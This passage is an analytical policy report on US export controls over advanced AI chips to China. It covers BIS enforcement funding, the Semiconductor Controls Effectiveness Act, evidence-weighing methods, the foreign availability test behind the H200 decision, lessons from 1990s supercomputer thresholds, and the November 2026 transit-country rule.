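| BIS as a whole | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
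| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

The request would give BIS 1,077 positions in total, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. Congress may approve much less. For 2026, BIS asked for $303 million (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, 2025) and got $235 million. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would cut the overall allocation that includes BIS by $670 million, so a large increase for the bureau would have to come out of other programmes' funding.

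Kessler said that enforcement officials have more cases and leads than they can handle, so new positions would probably raise the number of cases even if smuggling stayed the same.

### The Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act

H.R. 8287 would address the question that GAO left out by requiring a report on the effects of each chip control. Representatives Greg Stanton and Darrell Issa introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April 2026. As introduced, it would give the State Department's intelligence bureau 360 days to deliver the report, written with BIS and the Director of National Intelligence.

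The report would have to state each control's original purpose and determine whether the control still achieves it. That makes it harder for an agency to pick a new goal after missing the old one. The report would also have to identify the most successful controls, and any that failed to constrain China while disproportionately harming American companies. Where comparable foreign goods have undermined a control, it would have to specify whether they came from China or from American allies, because diplomacy might stop an ally's sales but not Huawei's.

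The authors would have to consult other agencies, companies and outside researchers. They would publish the report on the department's website, with a classified annex if needed.

The bill is not law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records that the committee approved it 43 to 0 on 22 April. The committee adopted one amendment from Stanton and rejected another 19 to 25, so the current version may differ in some details from the one introduced.

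In June, Stanton proposed adding the same reporting requirement to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists no amendment under Stanton's name. Shepardson and Freifeld describe several chip measures in the final text of 8 December but don't mention this one, although they could easily have missed a short reporting requirement in a bill of more than 4,000 pages.

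Even if the requirement became law in January 2027, the report would not be due until the end of that year. It would also be a single report, while the chip market changes every few months.

### Comparing rival explanations

Whoever writes such a report must combine evidence that points in different directions. A good first step is to list the rival explanations and what each one predicts, which intelligence analysts call analysis of competing hypotheses. The table below applies this method to Nvidia's decision to stop shipping licensed H200s to China in late 2026.

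| Indicator | Chinese chips won the orders | Smuggled chips met the demand | Beijing blocked purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's sales rise | Expected | Neutral | Expected |
| The resale premium for Nvidia chips rises | Unexpected | Unexpected | Expected |
| Licensed chips wait at the border | Unexpected | Unexpected | Expected |
| Gaps between countries' customs records widen | Neutral | Expected | Neutral |
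| Companies free to buy Nvidia choose Chinese chips | Expected | Unexpected | Unexpected |

The first row shows that Huawei's sales would rise whether its chips had caught up or Beijing were blocking purchases. People often cite the rising sales as evidence that the chips have caught up, but the second and third rows are more useful because they separate the two explanations. The rise in H200 prices and the reported stock of H200s in Hong Kong both favour the last column, even if AsiaOne's sources exaggerated the size of the stock.

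An analyst should look hardest for evidence that conflicts with an explanation, because almost any explanation has some evidence in its favour. More than one explanation can also be true at once. For example, Beijing may be blocking purchases while some of the blocked buyers turn to smugglers, and the analyst would then have to estimate how much each contributed. A fuller table would also include the conditions on Nvidia's American licences.

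### Updating a probability

The table shows which way the evidence points, and Bayes' rule shows how far it should move a judgement. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an analyst defines success for substitution as a replacement ratio above 0.8 and gives it a 30 percent chance. Then a report arrives that several large Chinese companies have cancelled orders for Nvidia chips. The analyst thinks there would be a 60 percent chance of such a report if substitution had succeeded and a 30 percent chance if it hadn't:

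new probability = (0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.18 ÷ 0.39 = 46%

The two chances affect the answer only through their ratio, which is 2 here, so 80 and 40 percent would give the same answer. The answer also depends on the starting estimate. The same report would move someone who began at 10 percent to 18 percent, and someone who began at 60 percent to 75 percent. Two reasonable people can therefore agree on how strong a piece of evidence is and still disagree about whether the controls are being undermined.

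Now suppose a second newspaper also reports the cancellations. How much this adds depends on where the newspaper got its information.

| Second report | Ratio | Probability after both reports |
|---|---|---|
| Has its own, independent sources | 2 | 63% |
| Shares some sources with the first | 1.2 | 51% |
| Repeats the first | 1 | 46% |

An analyst who treats a repeated report as independent will reach 63 percent instead of 46, and counting a third copy would raise it to 77 percent. This mistake is easy to make with chip smuggling, because the main estimates share data and newspapers may interview the same traders. Before counting a second report, the analyst should find out who first supplied the information. This is harder with classified evidence, since an agency may hide the source even from other officials.

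The absence of reports can also be evidence, but it is often weak. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a data centre operator is diverting chips, and inspectors visit one such operator in ten and always detect diversion when they visit. If nobody has reported a problem, the probability falls only to 28 percent, because inspectors most likely never visited.

The analyst should write down these chances before seeing the evidence, because people are tempted to believe afterwards that they expected a surprising result.

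### Sources with an interest in the answer

A claim is weak evidence if the speaker would make it whether or not it was true. Nvidia would probably warn about Huawei's progress either way, so the likelihood ratio for such a warning is close to 1.

Companies still have information that nobody else does. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Stanton, Stanton told the committee that no assessment of the controls could be made without the chip industry's input. An assessor does need the industry's data, but doesn't have to accept its conclusions. Serial numbers, order dates and cancelled contracts are much harder to slant than a forecast of lost market share.

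BIS has the opposite problem, since under its evaluation framework it grades rules that it wrote and enforces. Kessler told Congress that the bureau's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but this doesn't show that China got fewer chips. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary told a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. An agency that has to justify its budget this way has a reason to pursue rich American companies first, even though a small broker in Malaysia may be moving more AI chips.

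Giving the job to someone outside BIS helps but doesn't guarantee neutrality. The House Select Committee on China published a report in April 2026 on how China obtains chip technology, and its recommendations included passing the MATCH Act, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*. The State Department's intelligence bureau would be a better choice than BIS because it doesn't issue the licences. But the department helps review them, and BIS would help prepare the assessment.

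### Publishing the evidence or keeping it secret

Independent public assessment lets outsiders find gaps and mistakes, as Bloomberg did with Megaspeed's inventory. A short note on method that named no sources would have shown whether BIS's low estimate of Huawei's output included chips with foreign parts. Published estimates also let people check later whose forecasts were right.

There are also good reasons for secrecy. Smugglers who know which words investigators search for in shipping records can avoid them. Publishing the trigger for inspections would encourage buyers to stay just below it, as the rental threshold does. Publishing a detailed estimate of Chinese memory yields could expose the person who supplied the data. Companies may also share less if they expect a competitor or a prosecutor to read what they share.

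Most of these objections apply to publishing names, sources and exact triggers, and much less to publishing totals. BIS could publish the computing power it licensed each quarter, how many end-use checks it made on AI chips, and in how many of those it could not find the goods. Because Nvidia dominates the trade, such totals could reveal its sales, but it already reports its licensed revenue from China. BIS could delay the figures on failed checks by six months or a year to protect investigations.

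When evidence has to stay secret, an auditor with a security clearance could check the classified analysis and publish a judgement of its quality. GAO already does this for weapons programmes, and it could do the same for estimates of smuggling and Chinese chip production if Congress asked.

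## The legal test of foreign availability and the H200 decision

In US export law, foreign availability is the finding that a buyer can get a comparable substitute from non-US sources in quantities that make a control ineffective. The export regulations (15 C.F.R. Part 768) set out how the Commerce Department makes this finding. President Trump reportedly used similar reasoning in December 2025 when he decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 to China, but his administration did not follow the procedure, which does not cover AI chips.

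### The four criteria

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, a foreign item has to meet all four criteria in the table.

| Criterion | Meaning | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | The country makes the item or can get it from a third country | Advertisements, sales receipts, shipping documents |
| Non-US source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction | Manufacturers' names, lists of parts and their origins |
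| Sufficient quantity | There is enough to make the control ineffective | Serial production, stocks, spare factory capacity |
| Comparable quality | The item fits the control-list entry and is similar in function, technical approach, performance, maintainability and service life | A sample, user records, laboratory comparisons |

BIS usually wants several kinds of evidence for each criterion.

For a group of "controlled countries" that includes China, "sufficient quantity" means enough to meet the country's military needs, so that American exports would add little to its military potential. A Chinese supplier could therefore meet this criterion while leaving most Chinese companies short of chips.

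### Starting an assessment and overriding the result

| Who starts it | When | Deadline for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| A company | At any time, or within 90 days of a refusal if it wants that licence approved | 4 months |
| A technical advisory committee, which advises Commerce on a class of goods | At any time | 90 days |
| The Secretary of Commerce | At any time | None |

The time limit for an assessment starts only when BIS accepts there is enough evidence to open one. BIS then announces the assessment publicly and asks the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies for information.

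If the Secretary finds foreign availability, Commerce must lift the national security control, or approve the refused licence unless there is a foreign policy reason not to. The President can keep the control anyway for six months, and can extend it for up to 12 more months by certifying to Congress that negotiations to end the foreign supply are making progress. If the supply continues after the negotiations, BIS must remove the licence requirement.

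This override makes sense when an ally is selling the item to an adversary and Washington can ask the ally to stop, but applying it to Huawei would mean asking Beijing to stop a Chinese company from supplying China.

### The one recent precedent

The only assessment listed on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Office of Technology Evaluation* page concerned plasma etching machines, which carve circuit patterns into wafers. In July 2014 the trade association SEMI claimed that China could already get comparable machines from a Chinese manufacturer. BIS opened an assessment in September. Its staff consulted other agencies and exporters, and visited a Chinese producer of the machines and a Chinese chip factory that used one. In February 2015 BIS announced that the machines met all four criteria (Federal Register (2015)).

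The finding did not end the control at once. BIS asked the State Department to propose removing the machines from the Wassenaar countries' shared list. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) made the machines eligible for a licence exception for civilian users.

### Why the procedure does not bind the AI chip rules

Part 768 is based on the Export Administration Act of 1979, most of which Congress repealed in 2018. The procedure is still in force because the Export Control Reform Act, which replaced the old law, keeps existing regulations in effect until the government changes them (U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019)).

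A bigger obstacle is that Part 768 applies only to items that the control list formally labels as controlled for "national security". The Bureau of Industry and Security gives "regional stability" and "anti-terrorism" as its reasons for controlling AI chips. Part 768 therefore appears to give Nvidia no way to demand a decision on the H200. The labels are a little odd, since the Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the original chip rules partly by China's efforts to modernise its military. The procedure can still apply to goods that have the national security label, as the etching machines did.

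The 2018 law is broader but much vaguer. It requires the Secretary of Commerce to set up a process for assessing whether a foreign item is comparable in quality to any item controlled under the law, and available in sufficient quantities to make the control ineffective. The process must include "a mechanism to address that disparity". The process covers AI chips, but the law sets no deadline, gives companies no explicit right to petition and does not require Commerce to lift a control if it finds that a comparable foreign item is available in such quantities. Commerce could presumably address the disparity by tightening the controls on chipmaking equipment instead. BIS's guidance on foreign availability describes only the older procedure.

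In 1988, Congress amended the old law so that the United States could not maintain a national security control on its own unless it had determined that there was no foreign availability, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). The current law says only that such controls are generally less effective when the item is widely available abroad. It also exempts most export control decisions from the usual procedures for court review, so a company would probably struggle to force an assessment by suing.

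BIS uses a simpler test in its controls on goods for supercomputers and advanced chip factories. An applicant can get case-by-case review if a foreign-made item outside those controls "performs the same function". This test has no quantity requirement, so it is much easier to meet than the one in Part 768.

### The reported reasoning for the H200

Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) bases its account of the administration's reasoning on one unnamed person familiar with the deliberations. According to that person, officials considered options from selling China no AI chips to flooding its market with them. They concluded that the H200 carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance.

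The officials' main example was the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. They found that it performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, a system of 72 Blackwell chips. They also expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, far above the government's June estimate of 200,000 Ascend chips for 2025. They expected that selling the H200 while withholding newer chips would keep American customers about 18 months ahead of Chinese ones.

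John Moolenaar (2025), the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, replied in a letter to the Commerce Secretary on 12 December. He accepted that the CloudMatrix beats the NVL72 on a single-server benchmark, but noted that it needs more than five times as many chips. He argued that the right measure is a country's aggregate compute. He also cited the teardown showing that the 910C contains parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, and doubted that China could make the chip at scale without them.

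Moolenaar asked for a briefing on the evidence by 15 January 2026, which turned out to be the day the new H200 rule took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security made no foreign availability finding in that rule and did not mention Huawei. It justified the change by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI.

Eric Hirschhorn, who signed the 2015 finding on etching machines, called the H200 decision "a terrible mistake", according to The Express Tribune (2025). He objected to trading national security for commercial advantage. His criticism is hard to dismiss as opposition to any loosening of controls, because he was willing to find foreign availability when BIS had inspected the evidence.

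### Judging quality by chip, system or country

TechRadar's *Is the US afraid of Huawei?* gives the CloudMatrix's speed as 300 petaflops, or 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. For each of its 384 chips:

300,000 ÷ 384 = 781 trillion operations per second

TPP = 781 × 16 = 12,500, or 0.79 H100e

The table compares Huawei with Nvidia at three levels. It counts each Blackwell as 2.5 H100e and uses Epoch AI's production estimates.

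| What is compared | Huawei (H100e) | Nvidia (H100e) | Huawei as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip: 910C and H200 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 79% |
| One system: CloudMatrix 384 and NVL72 | 303 | 180 | 168% |
| Output in 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million | 4% |

Chip for chip, the 910C is weaker than the H200, but Part 768 requires comparable quality, which need not mean equal performance. A comparable item must have the characteristics in the control-list entry. The 910C would meet that part of the test because its TPP is 2.6 times the threshold of 4,800. Whether it is also "alike" in the other key characteristics is a matter of judgement, and the H200's better software and memory count against it.

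The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* argues that the H200 is better than any chip Huawei plans to make for at least two years. This was consistent with Huawei's plans at the time of the decision. The company planned to launch the Ascend 960, which would perform close to the H200, at the end of 2027. According to Peddie's account of its roadmap, Huawei has since moved that launch forward by three quarters, so the gap could be shorter if the company keeps to the new date.

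Officials had some legal basis for comparing individual systems, because the US rules control computers that contain restricted chips as well as the chips themselves. This comparison is also useful for a buyer who needs many chips to work together to train a large model.

But system size is a design choice, so Huawei could beat a larger Nvidia system by adding more chips, even if each chip were no better. A system with five times as many chips also has more parts that can fail, which matters because Part 768 counts maintainability as part of quality. And the comparison was with Blackwells, which the US government was still withholding. A system of 384 H200s would have 384 H100e, about a quarter more than the CloudMatrix.

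Moolenaar's countrywide measure is the best for judging how much AI China can develop and run. Every extra chip in a CloudMatrix is one that another Chinese customer can't have, so a design that uses many weak chips doesn't overcome a national shortage.

The White House's production figure of three million 910Cs does little to change this. That many chips would equal 2.4 million H100e, about 10 percent of Nvidia's expected output, and the shortage of high-bandwidth memory makes even that level of production implausible. However, national output measures quantity, which Part 768 treats separately from quality.

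### How much is sufficient

The 910C easily meets the first criterion, since Huawei makes and sells it in China. It probably meets the second, because Huawei is outside US jurisdiction. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are foreign too, so their parts don't make the chip American.

A positive finding would still be awkward, because Commerce would be loosening a control in response to a Huawei chip that it treats as illegal to use. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance that amounts to a ban on anyone using, selling or servicing the 910B, 910C and 910D without permission, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*. Part 768 doesn't explicitly exclude supply obtained by breaking the rules, but counting it would reward evasion.

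Moolenaar's point about foreign parts is stronger as an argument about quantity, since chips made from stockpiled parts are not a lasting supply.

Whether foreign supply is large enough depends mostly on what the control is meant to achieve. The military figure below is invented because no public estimate exists.

| "Sufficient" means enough to | Amount needed (H100e) | Does Huawei's 2026 output of 880,000 cover it? |
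|---|---|---|
| Meet China's military needs | Suppose 100,000 | Yes |
| Replace the H200s that the January rule could allow | Up to 1 million | No, since other buyers already want Huawei's chips |
| Replace the H200s that Chinese companies reportedly ordered | More than 2 million | No |

The figures for permitted and ordered H200s come from *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The orders are good evidence that Huawei was not meeting commercial demand, though buyers who expect rationing sometimes order more than they need.

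Supporters of the sale can make a serious case from the first row without relying on the CloudMatrix comparison or assuming that Huawei can supply millions of 910Cs. Part 768 defines sufficiency by military needs, and Beijing can give its armed forces first claim on Huawei's chips. If the military already has what it needs, refusing to sell H200s to a Chinese shopping company costs Nvidia revenue without making China's military much weaker.

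Opponents can reply that military and commercial AI are hard to separate. The military may later use a model that a company trained for its customers, and a larger commercial industry gives the military access to more engineers and better models. On this view, military potential depends on the country's total compute, and Huawei can't supply nearly as much compute as American chips would add.

The opponents have the better argument if the controls are meant to limit China's AI development as a whole, as both recent administrations have usually said. A finding of foreign availability based only on direct military needs would be easier to defend, but it would require an estimate of those needs, which the administration has not published.

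### What the January 2026 rule allows

The rule introduced case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips, but only for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A shipment sent directly from Taiwan still faces a presumption of denial. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of it there.

Trump's announcement called for a 25 percent payment to the United States (Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026)), but the 2018 law forbids any fee for a licence. Because the chips have to enter the United States for testing, the government can collect the money as an import tariff instead.

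The volume limit applies to each product separately and counts everything sold since its launch:

total computing power sent to China and Macau ≤ 50% × total computing power shipped to customers for use in the United States

The Institute for Progress estimates that this would allow about 787,000 to 1 million H200s, which implies American shipments of roughly 1.6 to 2 million. Few American customers still buy new H200s, so the limit should now rise only slowly. The limit depends only on American sales and would not change if Huawei's output doubled or collapsed, so it is a poor way to match exports to what China can already make.

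At the upper end, the institute puts the permitted H200s at about four times the computing power that China could make domestically in 2026. Epoch AI's estimates imply much lower ratios, with one million H200s equal to about 1.1 times the computing power of all of Huawei's 2026 output and twice that of Huawei chips with Chinese memory. On any of these figures, one million H200s and China's new domestic chips would together provide more than twice the computing power of the domestic chips alone in 2026, and about five times as much on the institute's figure.

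A separate condition could reduce the number considerably. The exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American customers. The Institute for Progress finds little evidence that selling existing stock would break this condition, since American demand for new H200s had fallen. It does find evidence that making more H200s would break it, because every 100,000 made could delay about 75,000 Blackwell B200s, which use the same memory. The United States would then lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained.

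Read strictly, the rule therefore lets Nvidia sell little beyond its existing stock. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in late 2025 and made another 250,000 by early March 2026. BIS gave no method for checking whether production for China displaces production for Americans, so enforcement depends largely on how thoroughly its licensing officers investigate.

The remaining conditions are about who uses the chips. The exporter has to:

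- confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use;
- describe the buyer's physical security;
- list any remote users in China and seven other countries.

A buyer that rents out the chips also may not pass the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) of a model trained on them to a user not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this could stop a customer from publishing its model for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do. BIS would find it very hard to check any of these promises inside China.

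### Selling chips to take revenue from Huawei

The administration also had an argument for the sale that doesn't depend on whether the 910C is as good as the H200. Officials believed that refusing to sell China any American chips would help Huawei, according to ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*. They also hoped that Chinese developers would keep building on American technology. Nvidia's CUDA software makes this plausible, because developers who have written code for it must spend time and money to switch to Huawei's chips.

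A formal foreign availability test would not capture these benefits. A sale could be worth making even if Huawei's chips were much worse, if it diverted enough money from Huawei's future research. One million H200s at the reported price of $27,000 each would cost Chinese companies $27 billion, some of which they might otherwise spend on Ascends.

Whether Huawei loses sales depends on whether it has chips to spare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese companies want 2 million H100e in a year and Nvidia sells them 1 million.

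| Huawei's capacity (H100e) | Huawei's sales without the H200 | Huawei's sales with the H200 | China's extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 1 million |
| 2 million | 2 million | 1 million | None |

In the first row, Huawei still sells everything it can make, so the H200s add to China's compute. In the second row, each H200 replaces Huawei chips. Both of the administration's arguments therefore depend on Huawei having plenty of chips, but production estimates for 2026 are much closer to the first row.

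Nvidia's sales could still hurt Huawei during a shortage by forcing it to cut prices, and they could slow the spread of Huawei's software. But Beijing has limited H200 purchases and steered them towards training, where Chinese chips are weakest. That gives Chinese developers the American chips they need most while protecting much of Huawei's market.

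## Revising a rule when its assumptions fail

In the 1990s the United States used a performance threshold to limit exports of powerful computers, much as it now does with AI chips. Ordinary computers kept catching up with the limit, and two administrations kept raising it. Their experience is useful for judging today's controls, and it produced a method for setting a threshold.

### Finding a defensible threshold

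The old rules measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Sellers needed a licence to send anything above a set level to countries such as China and Russia. The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a Stanford University study of where that level should be. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, started from three premises:

- Some problems of great importance to national security require a powerful computer.
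- Countries of concern have the skills to work on those problems.
- Governments can keep the computers away from those countries.

Without the dangerous uses or the skills, a control has no purpose. If governments can't keep the computers out, it has no effect.

The premises imply a range for the threshold. The lower bound is the most powerful computer that countries of concern already have or that is too common to control. The upper bound is the least powerful computer that can do a dangerous job well enough to be useful. A threshold below this range would cover computers that can't be controlled, and one above it would let dangerous computers through. If the lower bound rises above the upper bound, no threshold is defensible.

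Goodman and colleagues considered a computer hard to control if it was small, sold in large numbers through many dealers, and easy to upgrade. They allowed up to two years after launch for a new model to become that common.

| Level | MTOPS |
|---|---|
| Lower bound in mid-1995 | 4,000 to 5,000 |
| Military research and development uses begin | About 7,000 |
| Lower bound forecast for late 1996 or 1997 | About 7,500 |
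| Uses in military operations begin | About 10,000 |
| Lower bound forecast for before 2000 | Over 16,000 |

In 1995 a threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 would have covered both groups of uses. The study forecast that the lower bound would pass the level where the research uses began within about two years, and the level where the operational uses began by the end of the decade. Goodman and colleagues therefore recommended recalculating both bounds at least every twelve months.

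Goodman, Wolcott and Homer repeated the exercise in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They found the controls still viable but much weaker, because few uses were at once extremely important, within a hostile country's abilities, and dependent on computers that governments could still control.

### How the computer threshold rose

The table shows the level above which a civilian buyer in China needed a licence. It combines figures from GAO and from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

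| Year of announcement | Threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

From 1996 until August 2000, military buyers faced a lower limit, which started at 2,000. Exporters had to judge for themselves whether a Chinese or Russian buyer was military. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Some exporters judged badly or broke the rules, and a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory received 17 computers illegally, according to GAO.

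GAO also criticised the evidence behind the 1996 change. It found that the Stanford study had no empirical support for calling computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS uncontrollable, and that the government had not analysed the threat from selling them. Officials couldn't explain why they chose a threshold of 2,000 for military buyers when their own study had concluded that computers below 4,000 could not be controlled. GAO also found that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to China or Russia from foreign suppliers without restrictions. That finding doesn't contradict the study, which mainly claimed that American machines had become too numerous to track.

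The 2002 increase had even weaker support. The government predicted that ten named companies would soon sell servers of about 190,000 MTOPS, but GAO contacted all ten and found only one making them. Commerce had not done a foreign availability assessment because, its officials said, industry had made its case informally. The law also required an analysis of military uses and their effect on national security, and GAO found the analysis of both inadequate.

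GAO was right that the evidence was poor, but by 2004 the 1996 limit would have covered many ordinary office machines. Most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS by then, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson.

The measure itself was also failing. Users had begun to link many cheap computers into clusters, which a control on individual machines could not prevent. GAO reported in December 2000 that these clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000.

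### Applying the method to AI chips

Read literally, the Stanford method implies that today's threshold is too low. The main control starts at a TPP of 4,800, but Huawei's 910C has a TPP of about 12,500. Smuggled H100s are also common enough that Chinese dealers advertise them.

But the method is based on the performance of the best available machine, not on how many machines a country has. That made sense when one computer could do the work the controls were meant to prevent. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, engineers reportedly designed the F-22 fighter on a single 958-MTOPS supercomputer. Developers of leading AI models need thousands of chips, so a few good ones in China don't make the control pointless.

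A better version would calculate both bounds in total compute, with the lower bound set at what China can get despite the rules and the upper bound at what a dangerous use requires. Estimates of China's stock give a rough figure for the lower bound, but there is no official public figure for the upper one. The same gap existed in the 1990s, when, according to GAO, officials had not identified what computing performance particular countries needed for military work other than nuclear weapons. Without a figure for the upper bound, an agency can show that a threshold is hard to enforce but not whether it still protects anything.

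### Planning for failure in advance

Assumption-Based Planning is a way to prepare for such failures before they happen. RAND, an American research organisation, developed it mainly for the US Army's long-term planning, according to RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Dewar explains in *Assumption-Based Planning* that the method's purpose is to make planners confront uncertainty openly. The method isn't meant to predict how likely a plan is to succeed.

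Planners first list the assumptions behind a plan. They then pick out the ones that are "load-bearing", meaning that the plan would have to change significantly if they were false, and that events could plausibly break. For each of these they prepare three things:

- a signpost that would show the assumption failing;
- shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true;
- hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

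For the chip controls, inspecting data centres abroad is a shaping action. Preparing defences against a Chinese military with plenty of AI compute would be a hedging action. In 2000, GAO similarly recommended that the Defense Secretary determine what countermeasures the United States would need if rival militaries gained from better computers.

The next table applies the idea to the chip rules and adds a trigger value, the level at which officials would carry out the prepared response. All the values are illustrative.

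| Assumption | Signpost | Trigger value | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|---|
| China can't make good AI chips in quantity | Compute from chips with Chinese processors and memory | 10% of Nvidia's output for a year | Tighten equipment controls if the factories still need foreign tools; otherwise consider raising the chip threshold |
| China can't make enough good memory | CXMT's HBM3E yield | Above 50% for three quarters | Seek allied limits on the tools and parts CXMT still imports |
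| Exported chips stay where declared | Missing servers in a random sample of 300 in one country | 6 | Require licences for that country |
| Chips just under a limit do little harm | Chinese purchases of a new chip within 10% of the limit | 20,000 H100e in a quarter | Lower the limit with immediate effect |
| Rentals under the threshold do little harm | Separate sites renting just under it to one Chinese group | 5 | Count all of the group's rentals together |
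| Chinese companies will buy what Washington licenses | Licensed chips waiting for Beijing's permission | Over half for six months | Leave the rule alone and correct the estimate of compute withheld |

Sales of the H20 would have set off the trigger in the fourth row. Nvidia sold China H20s totaling about 224,000 H100e in less than two years, an average of at least 28,000 H100e a quarter.

A trigger has to be high enough to ignore ordinary errors and low enough to catch a real problem. Suppose that repairs and bad paperwork make 0.5 percent of servers impossible to find even in an honest country. An inspector who samples 300 servers would then have less than a 1 percent chance of finding six or more missing. If smugglers had taken 5 percent of the servers, the chance would be over 99 percent. If 2 percent were missing in total, the chance would be only slightly better than even, so a trigger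 of six would often miss moderate smuggling. Lowering the trigger to three would catch more smuggling, but honest countries would set it off about a fifth of the time.

Some of these values are also hard to observe. CXMT doesn't publish its yield, for example, so officials would need intelligence or a good proxy, such as how many new Ascend chips contain Chinese HBM.

### The revisions since 2022

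BIS has revised the chip rules many times, but it has not published triggers like these. The next table covers five failed assumptions. The count for each starts at the first clear public sign that it had failed, although officials may have known earlier. Most dates come from the Congressional Research Service.

| Assumption that failed | Public sign | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with slower links are safe to sell | News of Nvidia's H800, March 2023 | New performance limits, October 2023 | 7 months |
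| Chips under the 2023 limits are safe to sell | Nvidia announces the H20, November 2023 | Licence requirement, April 2025 | 17 months |
| Chip factories know who their customers are | News of a US order to TSMC, November 2024 | Due diligence rule, January 2025 | 2 months |
| China can have advanced memory if it can't buy the best processors | No single event | HBM control, December 2024 | 26 months after the first chip rule |
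| Chips sold to third countries stay there | Reporters count about 70 Chinese sellers, July 2024 | Five-country licence requirement, November 2026 | 28 months |

BIS knew about the H800 and the H20 because Nvidia, which designed them to fit the rules, announced them. The seven-month delay before BIS restricted the H800 is close to the time it needs to write a rule. According to GAO, BIS began work on the first chip rule in spring 2022 and released it that October. The 17-month delay for the H20 is harder to explain by drafting time. BIS also began licensing the H20 again in July 2025, about three months after restricting it, and the government then took 15 percent of the proceeds. New evidence about the chip's performance can't easily explain such a quick reversal, which came during trade talks with China.

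The response to Huawei's use of intermediaries to hide its orders at TSMC took only two months, but Huawei had already obtained millions of pieces of silicon before the scheme was discovered. A faster rule would not have recovered any of that silicon, though an earlier check on who was ordering the chips might have prevented much of the loss.

Early controls focused on processors and the machines that make them, so Huawei could keep importing high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for its own chips. Chinese memory makers were also adapting to the rules. The Congressional Research Service cites a report that CXMT had recalculated its chips' features to fall below the October 2022 limits.

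BIS did issue a rule covering third countries sooner. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 let eighteen close partners buy freely, limited the total computing power most other countries could buy, and applied a presumption of denial to China and other adversaries. But the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, and a replacement for its diversion controls took another 18 months. Malaysia's record GPU imports, the Megaspeed investigation and the Supermicro charges all came during those 18 months.

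These delays suggest that better monitoring would have helped most with TSMC. For the H20 and the transit countries, public signs appeared long before BIS acted, so disagreement over policy probably contributed more to the delay than missing information did.

### What the November 2026 rule changed

Since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose the five because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Chips for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements. A seller can therefore still supply an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia without the licence it would need to supply a Malaysian competitor.

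The exemption spares BIS many applications from large, well-known buyers. It also introduces the assumption that chips sold to American-owned companies stay where they should. A smuggler could exploit this by setting up a company in the United States with a subsidiary in Singapore. A good signpost would be large orders from American parent companies with no earlier data centre business, which BIS could look for in the sellers' reports.

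Smugglers may also move to other countries. India, for example, appears in the C4ADS shipment records but is not one of the five. To allow for this, the rule lets the Commerce Secretary add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions or a worse status under the export rules on countries that tolerate evasion.

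The power to add countries is close to a prepared response in Dewar's sense, because it makes the next step quick. But BIS has not published a trigger for using it, so a government that wants American chips can't tell how much diversion would put it on the list or what it would have to do to get off it.

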